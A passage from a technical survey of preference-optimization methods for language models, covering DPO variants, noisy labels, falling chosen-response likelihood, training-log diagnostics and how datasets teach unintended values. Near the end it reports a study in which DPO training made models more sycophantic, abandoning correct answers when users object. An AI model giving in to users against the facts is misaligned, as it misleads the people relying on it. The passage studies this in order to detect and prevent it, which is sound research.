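in whichever direction raises the model's loss, where $\delta$ sets the degree of caution.

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$, a model that already favors the first response trains as if the probability were 0.81. If $q$ is 0.55, the range runs from 0.39 to 0.71. The worst case in that range favors whichever response the model doesn't, so training holds the margin at zero. The same happens for any $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65, so DPO-PRO treats close calls as ties, which is what we would want for reject B. But if the label is simply "chosen" or "rejected," $q$ is 1 or 0, the range has no width, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

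Kim, Verma and colleagues tested it with Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. They corrupted the soft labels by mixing each with its reverse, and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | No corruption | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO (range over three settings) | 40.3–43.2 | 33.3–35.2 | 28.0–29.0 |

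DPO-PRO led only at 60%, where most labels are wrong and developers shouldn't use the data. At more realistic rates, Dr.DPO did best and DPO-PRO was worse than ordinary DPO. In the application it was designed for, writing scoring rules that decide which mothers a health program should call, DPO-PRO beat both alternatives on a known measure of quality, with and without added corruption. All the trained models scored higher with added corruption than without it. Kim, Verma and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already very noisy, and that the extra noise kept the models from fitting quirks in those labels.

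### Filtering

Filtering removes doubtful pairs before or during training. In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) first train a model on the whole dataset. They drop pairs that the original model ranked wrongly and whose ranking got worse with training, then remove some of the pairs that the trained model barely separates. Removing 6% of the pairs this way raised the length-controlled win rate by two to four points on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. When they had already arranged the batches to contain a wide spread of margins, filtering added less than two points. They also varied the share removed on one model, and performance peaked at 10%.

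The filter cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model has trouble learning. It would probably remove both the pair with B and the pair with near-copy C, although C's missing rinse is a real fault. The experiments on difficulty showed that such filters can also delete correct but uncommon preferences.

Results for filtering depend heavily on the data. ROPO alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and removing suspect pairs. In Cho and colleagues' tests on uncorrupted UltraFeedback, its average win rate against DPO was 59.6%, close to PLC-DPO's 60.7%. Across all their datasets, with the same settings, ROPO averaged 46.7%, with a low of 12.7%, while PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%. A developer who filters should check the result on each dataset.

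### Explicit ties

If the judge can say that two responses are equally good, nobody has to guess later. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that include ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice. With threshold $\alpha$, the probabilities are

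$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$, so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. For pairs with a winner, training widens the margin, as in DPO. For tied pairs, it pulls the margin back to zero, so the language model learns that neither response is better. The other tie model, Davidson's, has a similar effect but pulls the margin of tied pairs toward zero less strongly.

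They tested both on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence, used the best and worst as a clear pair, and used the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. When they gave ordinary DPO the tied pairs, with the slightly better one as the chosen response, its performance dropped. The tie-aware losses avoided the drop, performing about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the reference model.

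Training on explicit ties therefore did not produce better translations than discarding them, but it did improve the model's judgment of which pairs were close. Discarding ties keeps the model from learning wrong labels, but does not teach it that two good answers can be equally good. On held-out tied pairs, DPO trained only on clear pairs gave margins that averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly favored one of two equally good translations, in no consistent direction. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3.

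Cho and colleagues found a larger benefit when ties were common and unlabeled. As they replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. PLC-DPO was less sensitive to natural disagreement among annotators. On a dataset with several human judgments per pair, the weight it gave to the tied case rose only from 0.081 when annotators agreed to 0.100 when most called the pair a tie.

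### Checking the hardest rejects before training

All of these losses compensate for wrong labels, but correcting the labels may take less effort. Xu and colleagues did this in reinforcement learning by adding a small language model that rechecks answers the rule-based checker has marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi list an average score of 54.5 with the added model, compared with 51.8 for the checker alone.

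Preference data have no answer key, but errors are easier to find when they concentrate among hard rejects. In the earlier example, a developer who rechecked only the hardest tenth of the rejects by reward score would see 60% of the errors. Removing those would lower the error rate from 10% to about 4% and keep the 40 true hard rejects in every hundred checked. The second judge should be able to call a tie and should not be too similar to the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. Some of the rechecking should therefore go to people, especially for prompts where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

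## Keeping the chosen response likely during training

DPO can make the chosen response less likely even when every label is correct, because its loss doesn't require that response to stay likely. Several changes to the loss prevent this, but with some of them the model learns very little from the rejected responses.

### How the loss improves while the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the reject loses more log-probability than the chosen response does. Log-probabilities cannot rise above zero but have no lower limit. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) gives the example of a chosen response with an initial probability of 0.4 and a reject with 0.1. Driving the reject's probability to zero minimizes the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the chosen response certain would raise its implicit reward by only 0.09, so a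 margin of 0.8 would have to come almost entirely from lowering the reject's probability. This ceiling matters less for long responses. The chosen answer to the bleach question starts at a log-probability of −40, so its reward could in principle reach 4.

With one reject, the loss falls only if the chosen response gains on it, but with several, the loss can fall even if the chosen response falls behind one of them, as long as it gains enough on the others. For example, the softmax loss for a chosen response and three rejects, A, B and C, starts at $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the chosen response's implicit reward falls to −0.2 and all three rejects fall to −1, the loss drops to 0.85. With the chosen response still at −0.2, the loss is also 0.85 if B and C fall to −3 while A, the dangerous answer, stays at 0. In that case, A has become more likely relative to the chosen response, even though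 the loss has improved.

The chosen response's probability can start falling late in training. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), its log-probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout. Cho, Oh and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. DPO lowered both log-probabilities and the combined probability of the two responses, so other responses became more likely. Few developers would make 100 passes, but a short pilot run could end before the decline begins.

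### The imbalance between the two gradients

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, explain the decline by differentiating the loss. Let $x_1$ be the chosen response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ the same ratio for the reject. The DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}$$

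and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta}{x_1}\,\sigma(r^- - r^+), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta}{x_2}\,\sigma(r^- - r^+)$$

In DPO, the gradient on the chosen response is $x_2/x_1$ times the size of the gradient on the rejected response, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, each divided by its probability under the reference model. This ratio is 1 before training and falls as the model learns to separate the pair. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives an example in which the chosen response has a probability of 0.10, the rejected response has 0.02, and the reference model assigns them equal probabilities. The gradient on the chosen response is then a fifth of the gradient on the rejected one. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid rejected responses faster than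 it teaches the model to produce chosen ones.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion assumes that training adjusts the two ratios directly. Training actually adjusts the model's weights, and the DPO gradient pushes equally hard on the two log-probabilities:

$$x_1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\,x_2 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2}$$

In the *AdaDPO* example, suppose one step raises the chosen response's log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected response's by 0.1. The chosen response's probability then rises by about 0.011 and the rejected response's falls by about 0.002, which is the opposite of the predicted imbalance.

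A better explanation is that likely words respond less to training, as in the calculation for near-copies. The probability of a chosen response therefore gets harder to raise as it grows, while that of a rejected response gets easier to lower as it shrinks. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that unlikely rejected responses can keep falling in probability throughout training, which may raise the relative probability of other responses.

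A large imbalance doesn't imply that the chosen response is becoming less likely. *AdaDPO* distinguishes displacement, which concerns the probabilities themselves, from the imbalance in how fast one changes relative to the other. To detect displacement, a developer has to track the chosen log-probability directly.

### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response:

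$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The upward push on the chosen log-probability becomes $\beta\,\sigma(r^- - r^+) + \alpha$, while the downward push on the rejected log-probability stays the same. Cho, Oh and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ as common settings. With these values, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, so the new term supplies over 95% of the upward push from the start. Under the condition derived for near-copies, the chosen response would become less likely only if $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ exceeded 21 times $\|g^+\|^2$.

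However, the term can turn training into imitation of the chosen responses, with a small correction from the rejected ones. When Cho, Oh and colleagues plotted the loss, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 or 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, and an $\alpha$ of 10 favored moving far from the reference model. Even with $\alpha = 1$, their 100-pass run pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1. The term is also appropriate only if the chosen response is worth imitating. If both answers to an unsafe request comply and the judge picks the less harmful one, the model learns to write that answer.

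A value of $\alpha$ that works well in one experiment may work poorly in another, because the strength of the DPO part of the loss depends on $\beta$. Leng and colleagues also set $\alpha$ to 1, but they divided both parts of the loss by response length and used $\beta$ values from 2 to 15. For a single pair at $\beta = 2$, the DPO part of the upward push starts out equal to the likelihood part. At $\beta = 15$, it starts out 7.5 times as large as the likelihood part. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ is therefore a better guide than $\alpha$ alone.

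### Training on groups without the likelihood term

Leng and colleagues found the likelihood term critical for stable training on groups. These are Gemma 3 4B's average benchmark scores at the end of training, with $\beta = 2$. The model scored 27.9 before preference training.

| Loss | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a random pair | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| Mean-margin, 8 chosen and 8 rejected | 8.6 | 29.7 |

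Without the term, MPO also collapsed, at least in mathematics, where it averaged 3.3 instead of 21.4. The mean-margin model trained without the term scored 0.4% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers. It scored higher on IFBench, a test of following instructions, without the term (24.8) than with it (20.1), so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the collapse.

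Measurements on Olmo 3 7B support the explanation. Without the term, the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell substantially under all four group losses, and adding the term largely prevented the drop. The Gemma runs without the term used only one value of $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ or a lower learning rate might also have prevented the collapse.

The benefit was smaller in the mathematics experiment described earlier, in which Qwen3 4B sampled its own responses during training. It ranged from 0.7 points for all-pairs to 3.2 for softmax. Those scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show that several runs without the term improved at first and then collapsed.

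### Weakening the push on the reject

Another option is to reduce how much the loss gains from lowering the reject. *DPO-Shift* multiplies the reject's implicit reward by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(r^+ - f\, r^-\big)$$

If both implicit rewards fall by the same amount $R$, the quantity in brackets changes by $-(1-f)R$. With $f = 0.95$, this raises the loss. Under DPO, where $f = 1$, the loss doesn't change. With $f$ above 1, the loss would fall as both responses became less likely. *DPO-Shift* reports that Llama 3 8B quickly began to produce unreadable text when trained with $f = 1.05$.

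The method shrinks the margin between the two responses, and with a low $f$ the model ranks fewer test pairs correctly. The loss can still improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected response falls sufficiently further. The method helps only when the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions, which was true of 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. For the others, a smaller $f$ makes the chosen response less likely than it would be under DPO.

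Keeping the chosen responses likely doesn't guarantee better answers. With $f = 0.95$, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen test responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better. But the same model scored 6.44 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, slightly below DPO's 6.51. The best fixed setting, $f = 0.9$, scored 6.74, while $f = 0.5$ scored only 6.12.

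Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho, Oh and colleagues propose, limits the reject's contribution much more strictly. It replaces the reject's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(r^+ - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

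The mixture never falls below $1-\lambda$ times the reference probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further increase must come from the chosen response. If the dataset contains a single pair and the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability. The guarantee is weaker for a real dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

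With this protection, the model learns little from the rejected response. Once that response is a tenth as likely as before training, the downward push on its log-probability is only 9% as strong as the upward push on the chosen response. Small changes to a few words can make a long response ten times less likely, so Bounded-DPO may stop correcting a fault soon after it begins to correct it.

| Training data and test | DPO | DPO with likelihood term | Bounded-DPO |
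|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.3 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| UltraFeedback, IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| UltraInteract, GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO also beat DPO-Positive on all three tests, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Each figure comes from one run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the gains of one or two points on that test could be due to chance.

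Cho, Oh and colleagues leave groups of rejected responses to future work. If a developer used the same mixture for every rejected response in the softmax loss, making those responses less likely could barely reduce the loss. But each response's weight would then depend mainly on how far its likelihood had already fallen, and it would lose nearly all its influence after a small drop.

### Giving every response its own target

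Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), from Chen, He and colleagues, stops comparing responses with each other. It takes one response at a time and predicts whether it came from the ideal policy or the reference model. For a pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(r^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r^-)$$

The first term raises the chosen response's likelihood, and the other two lower the likelihood of both responses. The effects on the chosen response cancel at an implicit reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If its reward falls below zero, the loss pushes it up more strongly, whereas DPO does not counteract the drop as long as the rejected response's reward falls too.

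For a group of $n$ responses with one chosen, the balance point is $\log n$ and the downward weight on reject $i$ is $\sigma(r_i)/n$. With the implicit rewards from the earlier loss comparison (0 for the chosen response and B, −1 for C and −3 for A), the weights are 0.13 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.01 for A, whereas the softmax loss gave B 0.41. Lowering A or C cannot increase the weight on B, so a mislabeled reject is not pushed down harder as the other rejects fall.

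The drawback is that NCA stops raising the chosen response's probability once it reaches the balance point, even if a rejected response is still too likely. NCA also lacks the direct comparison that cancels the prompt-dependent term in DPO, so the model's probabilities must satisfy the normalization by themselves.

Chen, He and colleagues tested NCA on a Mistral 7B model with four scored responses per prompt. NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.34, and NCA won 59.4% of direct comparisons with DPO. However, DPO won 58.1% when it was trained on pairs matching the best response with each of the other three, so most of NCA's advantage could come from using more responses. When trained on ordinary pairs, NCA kept chosen responses from becoming less likely and outperformed DPO in mathematics and coding.

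*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each response a fixed target log-probability. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has 0, and the reference model is right half the time. At $\beta = 1$, the log-probability of a correct answer should rise by 0.38 and that of a wrong answer should fall by 0.62. If a wrong answer falls further, training pushes it back up. On four mathematics benchmarks, the version for fixed datasets averaged 38.3% with Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 37.0% for DPO, and 62.7% with Qwen3 8B, compared with 61.9%. This version also trained on extra responses from the reference model, so the fixed targets may not account for the whole gain.

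The table compares the methods on the earlier pair in which both responses became less likely, with implicit rewards of −0.2 and −1.0. It gives the next push on each log-probability as a multiple of $\beta$, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Loss | Push up on the chosen response | Push down on the reject |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DPO with likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$ | 10.31 | 0.31 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.32 | 0.30 |
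| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.53 | 0.00002 |
| NCA | 0.32 | 0.13 |

DPO-Shift stays very close to DPO, while Bounded-DPO barely trains on the rejected response. For groups of responses, the evidence is strongest for the likelihood term, and a developer can tune $\alpha$ to keep the rejected responses useful.

### When learning from rejects helps

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) studied whether to stop training on rejected responses at some point, since lowering their likelihood can do this much damage. They split the DPO gradient into a part that makes chosen responses more likely and a part that makes rejected ones less likely. They collected the final model's answers to new prompts, then measured at earlier checkpoints whether each part moved the model towards those answers.

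When Pythia 2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses had most of the influence on its final answers to new prompts from the same dataset, and the rejected responses had no clear influence. For prompts from a different dataset, the chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers, while the rejected responses moved it away from them. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3 1.7B showed a similar change.

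A part of the gradient can pull away from the final answers without being harmful. Wang and colleagues found that win rates fell when they removed the rejected responses early in training, and also when they removed the chosen responses late in training. They attribute this to the two parts of the gradient restraining each other, much as regularization does. Learning from rejected responses may therefore help a model handle unfamiliar prompts, as long as the chosen responses restrain that learning.

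They also tested a schedule that gradually moves weight from the chosen responses to the rejects:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^+ + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^-$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^+$ raises the likelihood of the chosen responses, $\mathcal{L}^-$ lowers that of the rejected ones, and $\lambda_t$ rises over time. This schedule improved average win rates over DPO on three models, with three runs each. The result is hard to reconcile with the likelihood term, whose share of the gradient grows as the margin widens. The removal experiments also suggest that taking $\lambda_t$ to 0 or 1 could hurt. A developer who tries the schedule should watch the chosen log-probability towards the end of training.

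### When rejects dominate training

Experiments with GRPO show the risk of weighting rejects too heavily. Ordinary GRPO gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. In *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the weight on right answers by ten and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems. Accuracy on MATH rose from 76.5% to 77.2%. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 90.3% to 92.8%, so the model also found a wider range of solutions.

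But when they repeated the training with identical settings, one run stayed fairly stable and another collapsed after about step 78, a risk that a single successful run would not have revealed. In the collapsed run, the number of problems the model failed on every attempt swung widely and eventually passed 110.

Their explanation uses a simplified model in which each possible answer has its own score. A sampled answer's score changes in proportion to $A - C\pi$, where $A$ is its advantage (its reward relative to the group), $\pi$ is its probability and $C$ is the sum of the group's advantages. In ordinary GRPO, $C$ is zero. With four right and four wrong answers, the advantages are 1 and −1, and dividing the positive ones by ten makes $C$ equal to −3.6. A wrong answer's score then rises if its probability is above 0.28. Training meant to suppress wrong answers can therefore raise the scores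 of the most probable ones. Complete solutions rarely have such high probabilities, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict when a run will fail.

DPO's gradient balances the two pushes, so the GRPO result applies most directly to methods that deliberately strengthen the push on rejects. The crash at $f = 1.05$ suggests that DPO also tolerates little strengthening of that push. Anyone who increases the weight on rejects should repeat the run with at least two random seeds.

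### Signs in the training logs

The loss and the average margin can both look good while a model gets worse. A developer should also log the chosen response's log-probability, each rejected response's log-probability, and each rejected response's share of the downward push on the rejected responses. The memory-saving method from Leng and colleagues already computes the weights needed for that share. Sampling answers to a fixed set of new prompts at regular intervals also helps, because probability can move to responses outside the data, as Mouiche and Bahi measured.

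If the chosen responses are usually longer than the rejected ones, the model may learn to write longer answers. The loss can also contribute, since *DPO-Shift* reports that DPO produced longer and less meaningful answers than its own method did from the same data. In reinforcement learning, a bonus for varied output can also cause repetition. When Yu and colleagues added one to GRPO, the model often repeated itself, and its accuracy on MATH fell from 76.5% to 75.8%.

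| Sign in the logs | Likely cause | Test that separates the causes | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen log-probability falls while the margin grows | The responses in some pairs are too similar, or training pushes all the rejects too far | Compare the fall in pairs with high and low CHES scores | If similar pairs cause most of it, filter them or cut their shared endings. Otherwise, add a likelihood term or lower the learning rate |
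| The loss falls, and the chosen response outranks fewer rejects | Easy rejects hide losses to hard ones, as in the mean-margin runs on LastFM, or the model is memorizing its data | Measure ranking accuracy for each reject, on both training and held-out prompts | If accuracy falls on training prompts, use softmax or select harder rejects. If it falls only on held-out prompts, stop earlier and recheck the labels |
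| The loss and ranking accuracy improve, but benchmark accuracy falls | Probability has moved to bad responses outside the data, or the preferences reward something the benchmark doesn't measure | Read new answers from before and after the drop, and check the chosen log-probability | If the answers are broken, return to an earlier checkpoint and add a likelihood term. If they are sound but different, review what the judge rewards |
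| One reject takes most of the downward push | The reject is mislabeled, nearly copies the chosen response, or contains a mistake the model keeps making | Ask a second judge to compare it with the chosen response, with ties allowed, and check how much text they share | Remove a mislabeled reject and cut the shared ending of a near-copy. Keep the pressure on a real mistake |
| Answers get longer | The chosen responses are longer than the rejects, or the loss has moved probability to rambling text | Repeat a short run on pairs of similar length | If the growth stops, keep the matched pairs or divide log-probabilities by length. If it continues, add a likelihood term |
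| Answers become repetitive | A bonus for varied output is too strong, or the chosen responses have become unlikely | Repeat the run without the bonus, and check the chosen log-probability | Reduce the bonus if the repetition stops. Otherwise, return to an earlier checkpoint and give the rejects less weight |

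## Checking which values the model has learned

A model can rank nearly every chosen response above the rejected ones and still have learned the wrong thing, because chosen and rejected responses usually differ in several ways at once. If the honest answers in a dataset are also the long ones, the training logs look the same whether the model learned to prefer honesty or length.

To tell these apart, we can define a learned value as a feature of responses that the trained model favors when the other features stay the same. A developer writes matched pairs of responses, $y_f$ with the feature and $y_{\neg f}$ without it, and computes

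$$V_f = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\neg f} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\neg f} \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term measures how strongly the trained model favors the feature. Subtracting the second term leaves the part that preference training added. This difference equals the average implicit margin on the matched pairs, divided by $\beta$. A large margin on ordinary pairs, which *HPS* treats as a sign of less harmful output, can't replace this measurement because it combines the effects of every feature that differs between the two responses.

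### A reward with two features

Suppose we score honesty $h$ and length $\ell$ on numerical scales, and the implicit reward is $a\,h + b\,\ell$, with both weights starting at zero. A training step on one DPO pair changes the weights by

$$\Delta a = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,(h^+ - h^-), \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,(\ell^+ - \ell^-)$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\eta$ sets the step size. Whatever the two responses share drops out, so training learns only along their differences. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first step gives:

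| The reject, compared with the chosen response | Change in honesty weight | Change in length weight |
|---|---|---|
| Less honest by 1, shorter by 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Less honest by 1, same length | 0.1 | 0 |
| Less honest by 1, longer by 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| More honest by 1, same length (wrong label) | −0.1 | 0 |

With the shorter rejected response, the weight on length increases twice as much as the weight on honesty. When an honest answer is then compared with a dishonest one that is a unit longer, the honest answer gains 0.1 for honesty and loses 0.2 for length, so the dishonest one scores higher. Training on more pairs of this kind doesn't change the result, because both weights keep growing in the same proportion.

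When the rejected response is as long as the chosen one, the pair teaches the model about honesty and not length. But if the judge chose the wrong response, the pair teaches dishonesty just as strongly. When a share $\epsilon$ of these labels is wrong, the average first update to the honesty weight is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$. With 40% of labels wrong, the update is a fifth of its full size, and above 50% it reverses.

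Adding rejected responses changes what the model learns only if they differ from the chosen response in different ways. If seven rejected responses are all less honest than the chosen one by 1 and shorter by 2, the model still learns to favor length twice as strongly as honesty. If one of them is paired with a response that is instead longer by 2, the length differences cancel at the start of training, and the model initially learns to favor only honesty.

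*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) links the first DPO update to the same kind of difference in a real model. All pairs have equal weight at that point, so the update follows their average contrast. The paper also gives a two-prompt example in which a rule that is better at selecting good responses erases a contrast that a worse rule keeps. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out the opposite problem. When candidates are near-duplicates in the model's features, some directions cannot be learned, however many comparisons the developer collects.

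### Shortcuts in contrastive learning

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested what an encoder learns when several features could separate the positive from the negatives. They trained encoders on images that each had one of ten colors, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify each feature from the encoder's vectors.

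Encoders trained with easy negatives represented color well but shape and texture badly. Making the negatives harder, by lowering the temperature or sampling negatives closer to the anchor, improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of color. Across 33 encoders, a lower contrastive loss went with fewer errors on color and more on shape and texture, so the loss was a poor measure of what the encoder had learned overall.

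Their explanation resembles the two-feature example. If the anchor, positive and negatives all have the same color, color doesn't help distinguish the positive from the negatives. They prove that, under idealized assumptions, the best encoder then discards color. Hard negatives match the anchor on features the encoder already uses, so concentrating on them pushes the encoder to rely more on other features and less on the original ones.

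DPO is less likely to discard a feature this way, because the language model already writes fluent answers before preference training. If both responses are equally polite, the pair does not directly train politeness, and the model should mostly keep its existing habits. The risk is greater for a value the model still has to learn. A dataset of only hard pairs about small factual errors teaches little about refusing dangerous requests.

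Their proposed remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the comparison harder without holding any feature fixed. It lowers the positive's score by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's by $\varepsilon$, then averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. The model learned shape, texture and color all better with this method. With a single negative, shifting the scores is equivalent to requiring a larger margin, much like the preference-strength loss of Khorasani and colleagues. It would be worth testing whether a required margin also helps a language model learn several values at once.

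### Matching the wording and reversing the stance

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested hard negatives on opinions. They wanted an encoder that places a statement near others its writer would agree with. Ordinary encoders place statements mostly by topic and wording, so they put a sentence saying that something "should be illegal" very close to one saying it should be legal.

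For each opinion, they had a language model write a hard example, with a negative that kept the wording but reversed the stance and a positive that kept the stance in new words. They also made easy examples, with a positive that repeated the original wording and a negative in different words. The table shows how often the trained encoder ranked two statements correctly, first on real opinions from 11 online deliberation datasets, then on held-out examples built like the hard ones.

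| Training examples | Real opinions | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Both sides easy | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| Hard positive only | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Hard negative only | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Both sides hard | 68.5% | 79.9% |

Hard negatives alone gave nearly all the improvement on the hard test but only about half the improvement on real opinions. If the positive also repeats the original wording, wording doesn't separate the two candidates, so training does less to reduce the encoder's reliance on it. When the positive and negative are both hard, the preferred statement shares less wording with the original, so training directly discourages that reliance. Too much of this training would teach the encoder to favor wording that differs from the original, so Blair and colleagues stopped after 46 steps.

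They also reversed some of the labels. Accuracy on the hard test fell to 77.1% with 10% reversed and 64.1% with 30%. At 50% it was 48.6%, almost exactly the untrained level, and at 90% it was 17.3%. The two-feature example predicts this pattern, since the average difference is zero when half the labels are wrong and changes sign when more than half are. Using 16 negatives instead of one made no difference on real opinions (68.6% and 68.7%), although 15 of the 16 came from other people's opinions and were not matched to the anchor.

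This study trained embeddings rather than a policy that writes text. In DPO, near-copies also risk causing likelihood displacement. For a language model, the closest equivalent of a hard positive would be chosen responses that express the same value in different styles.

### Values that come from the models behind the data

Some recent datasets use one model for every chosen response and a smaller one for every rejected response, with no judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how much this reveals about the label. If the larger model's responses have some feature with probability $p_c$ and the smaller model's with probability $p_r$, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

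$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't reduce that percentage.

In their data, the response from Qwen3-4B was longer than the one from Qwen3-0.6B for 82% of prompts. In the original dataset, which used many models and a judge, the chosen response was longer for 55% of prompts. Within each of two pairs of OLMo models, responses differed little in length, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote them. A classifier that saw only the formatting of math answers scored 83% for one of these pairs, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and 100% for another pair of models.

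The original dataset raised the average benchmark score of a small OLMo model by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. The models also learned to rank the single-pair data more accurately, as we would expect if they relied on shortcuts such as formatting differences. When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, three of four trained models improved. The researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect.

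The two models used to generate chosen and rejected responses can also teach a value that people reading the data would not notice. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. When they trained only on the half of the data with Qwen3-32B as the chosen model and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on those same responses, it was 0.6%.

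The training data contained almost no examples of giving in to users. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and chosen responses agreed with the user's stance no more often than rejected ones did. When exactly one response endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't make the trained model give in less. But Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and across 15 pairs of generators, the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

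Imitating the chosen responses without using the rejected ones produced less than half the increase. A developer therefore can't establish which values a dataset teaches just by reading it, and has to test the trained model. The test also needs a counterpart in which the user's objection is right, because a model that ignored every correction would score perfectly on the current version.

### Matched pairs for reward models and policies

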